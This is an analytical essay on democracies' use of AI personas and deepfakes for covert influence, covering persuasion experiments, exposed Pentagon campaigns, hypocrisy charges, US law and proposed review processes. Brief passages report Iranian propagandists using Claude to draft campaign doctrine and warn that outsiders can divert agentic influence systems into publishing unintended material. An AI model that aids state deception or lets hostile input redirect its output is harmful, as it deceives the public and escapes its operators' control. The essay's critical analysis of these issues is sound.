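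An AI persona has to write at a human pace, since a supposed shopkeeper who types 300 words in a second will not pass as human for long. Even at that pace, it would argue about as well as a champion debater, and an operator could run thousands at once. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

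### Paid participants and real audiences

All these people were paid to take part in surveys, and they read the article or stayed in the conversation because that was the task. On a platform, people see a message among everything else in their feed, and most scroll past.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, treat persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. They tested the first step with an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for talking to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimate that showing the same advertisement to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 votes.

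They also estimated that a chatbot costs $48–74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. But the comparison assumes that an advertisement keeps only 1% of its survey effect in real life, while a chatbot keeps all of it. The median expert they consulted expected advertisements to keep 14%. At that rate, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

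Low engagement in "Unheard Voice" is mainly evidence about whether operations reach people, while the survey experiments are evidence about whether the text persuades those it reaches. Brooking may therefore be right that most campaigns fail and change almost no minds, even when they use a highly persuasive model whose text could persuade people who had to read it. Advertising of the kind DiResta found around Entorno Diario can buy views, but a view lasting a second or two is very different from the median conversation of 14 minutes in the 2026 experiments on political attitudes.

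In an experiment with 5,198 Americans, Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI. A false human persona might still help an operator get into a conversation or hide a sponsor the audience dislikes, but the experiment did not test either possibility.

### Charges of hypocrisy

Byman worried that the United States would look hypocritical, and whataboutism is the usual way to exploit that. Political scientists tested the effect of whataboutism in two survey experiments, with 2,452 American adults in 2021 and 3,200 in January 2022. Participants read invented stories set in 2027 in which a foreign government either secretly gave $60 million to a candidate in France's presidential election or abused refugees. The United States condemned the conduct and promised to punish it. The accused government, randomly assigned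 as Russia, Turkey or Germany, then declined to comment, denied wrongdoing or pointed to American misconduct.

| American misconduct cited in reply | Fall in approval of the US response | Fall in support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Recent and similar | 18 points | 10 points |
| Decades old and similar | 13 points | 9 points |
| Unrelated (torture of terrorism suspects) | 7 points | No significant change |

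*Falls are in percentage points, compared with a reply of "no comment".*

A charge of hypocrisy from Russia, a hostile country, did about as much damage as one from Germany, an ally. The researchers estimated that nearly a third of the lost approval came from doubt that the American criticism was sincere, though the estimate depends on assumptions about cause and effect.

The largest of these effects probably applies when Washington condemns another state's fake accounts, because its own fake accounts are recent and similar. The stories also said that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the American misconduct. Reuters' investigation gives the real charge comparable support, but an unproven accusation might do less damage.

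In the second experiment, the US government replied to the criticism. None of its replies on election interference restored approval, including the claim that American interference promoted democracy. A government that defended its own fakes by citing their good purpose would be making much the same argument. On refugees, describing America's wider record of help won back 8 points of approval, and admitting fault while pointing to reforms won back 11. Admitting and correcting mistakes may therefore limit the loss of approval on some subjects.

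Neither story involved fake accounts or deepfakes. The participants were Americans judging their own government, but much of the audience for American criticism of Russian or Chinese disinformation lives in other countries. The political scientist Wilfred Chow lists as under review a study of how whataboutism shapes third parties' views of American foreign policy.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured citizens' trust after they were told that their own democracy ran fake personas. Related studies each leave out either fake personas or the citizens' own government. Most also used American or British participants rather than the foreign audiences that the exposed campaigns targeted.

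The experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give one group a true account of the Pentagon's anti-vaccine accounts, a second group a true account of similar Russian ones, and a third an unrelated article. They could then ask all participants how much they trust official health advice and have them judge whether each of a series of clips is real or fake. Those judgments would provide measured rates to replace the assumed 20% and 30% in the worked example. Comparing the first two groups would separate the damage done by a government's own conduct from the damage done by hearing about fakes in general. Running the same test in the Philippines would show whether the people the campaign targeted react more strongly than the American taxpayers who funded it.

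## Precedent, hypocrisy and the case for use under rules

The critics' objections about precedent and hypocrisy rest mainly on argument. People who want democracies to use these tools have arguments too, and most also want rules for their use.

### What an American precedent could change

Critics who warn about precedent may mean that American use of deepfakes would lead Russia and China to make them, encourage countries that have so far held back, or give every government an excuse.

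The claim about Russia and China is weak. A deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender, widely attributed to Russia, appeared in March 2022, seven months before SOCOM put deepfakes on its wish list. Other rivals have not waited for an American example either. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists have used the chatbot Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns.

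The claim that American use would encourage other countries is more plausible but poorly documented. *Government Use of Deepfakes* (Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian 2024), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites reports that Venezuela's government used a commercial program to create fake newsreaders who praised the economy. Someone reportedly used the same program to make videos supporting the 2022 coup in Burkina Faso. Neither case required American help, and the necessary hardware cost no more than about $10,000 by early 2023. The American example, if it matters, probably matters most to allied democracies, which are more likely than Russia or China to care whether the United States considers a practice acceptable.

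The claim about excuses is the strongest because it depends only on whataboutism, not on anyone changing their behaviour. A senior American officer told Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian that presidents think a lot about precedent, while subordinates "tend to be more focused on objectives". Whether anyone considers this risk may therefore depend on how senior the decision-maker is.

### Warnings, wish lists and foreign state media

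The United States was warning about deepfakes in the same period that it was trying to buy them. The State Department said when it announced its January 2024 framework that authoritarian governments use information manipulation "to shred the fabric of free and democratic societies". The request for undetectable fake internet users became public nine months later. The Intercept reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit also asked companies that year for help in combating deepfakes.

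Armies routinely build defences against weapons they also own, so the Defense Innovation Unit's request is not hypocritical in itself. The State Department's statement is harder to reconcile with SOCOM's plans, because the department treated the practice as a mark of authoritarian government.

Foreign state media have made use of the exposed American operations. China Daily's *Deceptive tactics deployed to promote pro-West, anti-China narratives on social media* summarised "Unheard Voice" fairly accurately, including the finding that hardly anyone engaged with the accounts. It then turned to Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. A fake persona and a sham outlet in the American network had posted about abuses there, and China Daily added that China had repeatedly protested against "such fake portrayal". The researchers' finding that the accounts were fake is not evidence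 that the abuses were. Evidence of the abuses comes from many other sources, but the fake accounts gave China Daily a way to discredit the whole subject.

Cuban state radio had even less need to distort the facts. Radio Rebelde's *The Pentagon's AI Propaganda Machine Comes to Latin America*, a reprint from the broadcaster teleSUR, closely follows The Intercept's investigation of La Tilde and quotes Emerson Brooking's mockery of the site. It also mentions "millions of unsuspecting readers" without evidence for the number. A Russian persona had similarly exploited the French operation of 2020 by exposing fakes that really were French. These examples show that rivals use the material, but not that it persuades their audiences.

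In April 2025 Marco Rubio, who had warned about deepfakes as a senator, closed the office that did much of the State Department's work against foreign manipulation. Rubio, by then secretary of state, said it had been used to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans". Uren (2026), in *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X*, had dealt with the office's predecessor, the Global Engagement Center, and found it rightly focused on foreign interference.

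Washington is open to the charge of hypocrisy because it still condemns foreign propaganda. In March 2026 Rubio sent embassies a cable calling foreign influence operations and falsehoods "a direct threat to U.S. national security", according to Satter (2026), in *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight 'anti-American propaganda'*. The State Department said it would use "every tool in our diplomatic toolkit" while protecting Americans' free expression. Special operations leaders also gave a warning in August 2026, according to Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*.

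So the charge of hypocrisy still applies, although the United States now does less of the work that the charge could damage. The cable may even strengthen the charge. In it, Rubio told diplomats to work with the Pentagon's psychological operations units and to recruit local influencers, which The Guardian described as an attempt to make American-funded messages feel locally organic. In 2022, State Department officers had told the Pentagon not to promote American policy through fake personas, because they did not want to be seen creating false grassroots support. The cable does not order anyone to use fake personas, but it links diplomats, who need to be believed, with units whose work includes deception.

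### The case for using AI

William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, told The Intercept in 2025 that the military was building AI influence systems out of necessity. He said state-affiliated groups in China "have explicitly designed AI at-scale systems for public opinion warfare", and that countering them "likely requires AI at-scale responses".

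Heidy Khlaaf rejected this defence in the same article. Khlaaf argued that offensive and defensive uses "are really two sides of the same coin", so the Pentagon could use the technology exactly as its adversaries do. Khlaaf also warned that outsiders can divert agentic systems from their task, so a campaign might publish material its planners never intended.

Khlaaf is right about the system SOCOM requested, since software that answers posts and suppresses dissent works the same way whatever its owner's motive. The argument is less convincing against AI that only finds fake accounts or drafts openly labelled corrections. Marcellino gives a good reason to work faster and on a larger scale, but does not explain in the quoted remarks why the senders would need to hide who they are.

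RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025) makes the institutional case. It describes AI as a way for influence staff to do more of what they already do: study audiences, plan and test messages, produce them and assess the results. RAND criticizes the Pentagon for buying these tools piecemeal, without an overall plan. It calls AI "a tool, not the answer", and also wants the military to be able to mount AI campaigns "where appropriate". It recommends guidelines for AI-generated output but leaves the Pentagon to write them.

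The RAND study drew on 18 interviews and a workshop with 24 people from military influence organisations, according to the Information Professionals Association's *RAND Report Recommends Plan for DOD Influence Activities to Leverage Generative AI*. It is good evidence of what practitioners want, but it did not test whether their campaigns change minds. A Pentagon office for irregular warfare commissioned the study, in which RAND concedes that influence activities increasingly affect Americans by accident, as The Sociable's *Pentagon looks to acquire generative AI for influence activities* (2025) reports.

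Austin Coombs, an Army psychological operations officer, wrote in a 2024 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that detachments have to split into small teams to cover large areas. He said AI would let each team produce more messages and test them on simulated audiences. Coombs thinks that leaving Russian and Chinese campaigns unanswered would weaken American influence and public trust. He also wants clearer limits, because current policies often give soldiers little specific guidance.

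Officials had already argued about this during the Pentagon's 2022 review. A senior defence official told Nakashima that some colleagues opposed any clandestine work online, but that "ceding an entire domain to an adversary would be unwise". The official added, "But we need stronger policy guardrails". The case for personas was that people might find an apparent Afghan woman or Iranian student more persuasive than the US government. Officials also wanted to be able to infiltrate closed terrorist chat groups, which nobody can do with an openly American account.

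A diplomat said the United States should not copy its adversaries' tactics because "we have the moral high ground". That objection applies even when the message is true. In 2020 Facebook disabled fake CENTCOM personas that had been spreading accurate information from American health officials about where Covid-19 began. Michael Lumpkin, who had run information operations policy at the Pentagon and later headed the Global Engagement Center, took a middle position. He wanted clandestine operations to have a narrow role supporting the military, with "intrusive oversight".

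### Enemy soldiers and foreign publics

Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official now at Georgetown University, told The Intercept that he would not worry much if enemy soldiers wrongly expected a raid on Wednesday by helicopter instead of on Tuesday by boat. His concern depends on how far the deception reaches. In spring 2026, the CIA distracted Iranian forces during the rescue of an American airman shot down in Iran by spreading a false story that he was already leaving by road, according to a Politico report that Uren cites. The Pentagon has also sought AI "personalities" for decoy mobile phones to fool enemy AI (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated 'personalities' for decoy cellphones*). Neither deception targets the public's beliefs about politics or health.

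The law of war makes a related distinction between ruses, which it permits, and perfidy, which it prohibits. Ruses include decoys, camouflage and false intelligence left for an enemy to intercept. Perfidy means betraying an enemy's trust in legal protection, for example by luring troops into an ambush with a fake invitation from the Red Cross.

John Tramazzo, an Army lawyer, judges deepfakes differently in war and in peace in a framework published by the Modern War Institute. He sorts them by whether they show a living person, a dead person, or an invented person or event, and by whether any real person shown consented. In war, commanders might show one of their own officers in several places at once, with the officer's consent. They might also fake a video of a terrorist leader to discourage recruits, although using a dead leader could break rules against degrading the dead. Tramazzo wants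 the military to develop deepfakes for armed conflict, but he thinks that short of armed conflict, the damage to American credibility outweighs any benefit.

So Tramazzo, who defends military deepfakes, would forbid their use in the kind of peacetime campaign that researchers have mostly exposed. His rule and Lohn's can lead to different conclusions. The fake video of the Evin Prison strike appeared during a war, but it was aimed at civilians, and the same accounts then told people to go to the prison. Asking who is being deceived, as Lohn does, is a better way to identify that danger than asking whether there is a war, as Tramazzo does.

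Limiting a deepfake's audience does not necessarily limit its effects. Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian imagine a deepfake of two Russian security chiefs discussing treason, leaked only to Vladimir Putin. His response could affect millions of people.

### What American law allows

Section 1631 of the defence act that Congress passed in late 2019 affirmed that the military may operate in the "information environment" to defend the United States and counter foreign disinformation. It lets the military run clandestine psychological operations without intruding on the CIA's authority over covert action. "Combatant commanders got really excited", a defence official told Nakashima. The same act ordered a study of how foreign powers use deepfakes as weapons.

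A covert action needs a formal presidential decision, known as a finding. Tramazzo thinks the Pentagon could probably use deepfakes to support military campaigns without one, because a related law treats clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activity. As of 2022, no specific rule required psychological operations to be truthful, although policy discouraged falsehoods.

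The military may not aim propaganda at Americans. Material that reaches them by accident does not necessarily break this ban, but a senior Pentagon adviser is responsible for limiting that exposure. Since July 2013, the State Department and the government's foreign broadcasters have been allowed to share material made for foreigners with Americans who ask for it, though they still may not spend money to influence American public opinion. This change does not apply to the Pentagon.

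SOCOM's commitment to human oversight comes from the Pentagon's Responsible AI framework. That is department policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite without asking Congress.

### A process for deciding

*Deepfakes and International Conflict*, a 2023 Brookings paper by Byman, Gao and colleagues, argues that democracies should not answer deepfake propaganda with deepfakes of their own, because they depend more than their rivals on an informed public. The researchers still expect security agencies to want deepfakes, and propose a formal review called the Deepfakes Equities Process.

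Their model is the way the US government handles newly discovered software flaws. An agency that finds a flaw must report it, and ten agencies then learn of it within one business day. Some may want to use it against an adversary, and others may want the manufacturer to fix it. If they cannot agree, they vote, and the losing side can appeal to the National Security Council.

*The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process* (2023), by the same four researchers, adapts the software process to deepfakes. An agency would submit a proposed deepfake for review before using it. The Justice Department would check whether it was legal, the Commerce Department would consider how social media companies might react, and other officials would raise the effects on Americans. The researchers admit that the software process is itself "murky", and outsiders know it mainly from one document published in 2017.

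The CSIS report added a presumption against use and seven questions, based on interviews with six senior figures from the military, intelligence, law, industry and a think tank. The questions can be applied to an invented case in which SOCOM proposes a fake Kyrgyz nurse, with an AI-made face and voice, who would post accurate warnings about Russia recruiting migrant workers for its army.

| Question | Answer for the invented nurse |
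|---|---|
| Would it work better than an honest method? | Doubtful. Most exposed personas drew little response, and a real source could publish the same facts. |
| Who would see it? | Anyone, since the nurse has to post publicly. |
| Could it harm innocent people? | Yes. Real nurses with similar warnings could face accusations of being American fakes. |
| Is it legal under international law? | Probably, since propaganda without coercion is usually allowed. |
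| Whom does it depict? | Nobody real, so the usual worry about faking a leader does not arise. |
| What is the goal? | Long-term influence, with no immediate threat to stop. |
| Could others trace it? | Quite possibly. Facebook easily identified the military's accounts in 2020. |

*The questions come from the CSIS report; the case and the answers are illustrative.*

The fake nurse should probably not be allowed, even though every warning is true, because readers would still be deceived about who was warning them. One retired general told the CSIS researchers that a deepfake "based on the truth" could be justified in an emergency. A former White House lawyer was stricter, saying "don't go there" about anything that would attract "lots of eyeballs".

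Some interviewees accepted deepfakes in retaliation, and one proposed a policy of no first use. But Russia and China have already used fake personas, so SOCOM could present almost any persona as retaliation. The Brookings paper's advice against replying in kind would close that loophole.

The approval process proposed in the CSIS report would also be difficult to scale. A White House commission, including a civil society representative with security clearance, would review each proposal, and the president would have to approve it. That might work for one fake video of a general, but it could not work for an automated system that runs thousands of personas unless the president approved whole categories in advance, which the report allows for later. Contractors and junior staff would then make the individual choices, and the Pentagon found in its own reviews that it had supervised its contractors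 poorly.

### Answering propaganda without fakes

Critics of AI fakes would rather see governments speak openly. Most American military influence work is already overt, and the simplest improvement would be to name the sponsor in every post instead of on an "About" page. Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian suggest that a government trying to stop a genocide might do better to release genuine evidence of the leader's plans, for instance over the country's mobile phone network. If no footage exists, it could publish a clearly labelled AI reconstruction, as documentary makers do with dramatised scenes. Audiences may still distrust anything with an American label, which is partly why personas were used. Broadcasters such as Voice of America, which work at arm's length from the government, can partly overcome that distrust, but the Trump administration has cut their funding.

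Exposing rivals' operations is the other main alternative. The former White House lawyer recommended getting "out in front of Russia's deepfakes" with the facts and using cyber operations to disrupt the people spreading them. Ordinary viewers need that help because they struggle to spot fakes themselves. In CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, a study of nearly 1,300 North Americans, participants told real from AI-made media only 51.2% of the time, about the same as guessing, and did worse when the recording was in a foreign language.

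Uren argues that the 2025 closure largely left the job of exposing disinformation campaigns to private companies, some of which do not care. In his cable, Rubio tells embassies to use X's Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts. The notes address individual claims but do not identify the networks behind them, and coordinated fake accounts can block a note by making users appear divided. Intelligence Online reported that by October 2025 the State Department was considering reopening some of its counter-propaganda offices.
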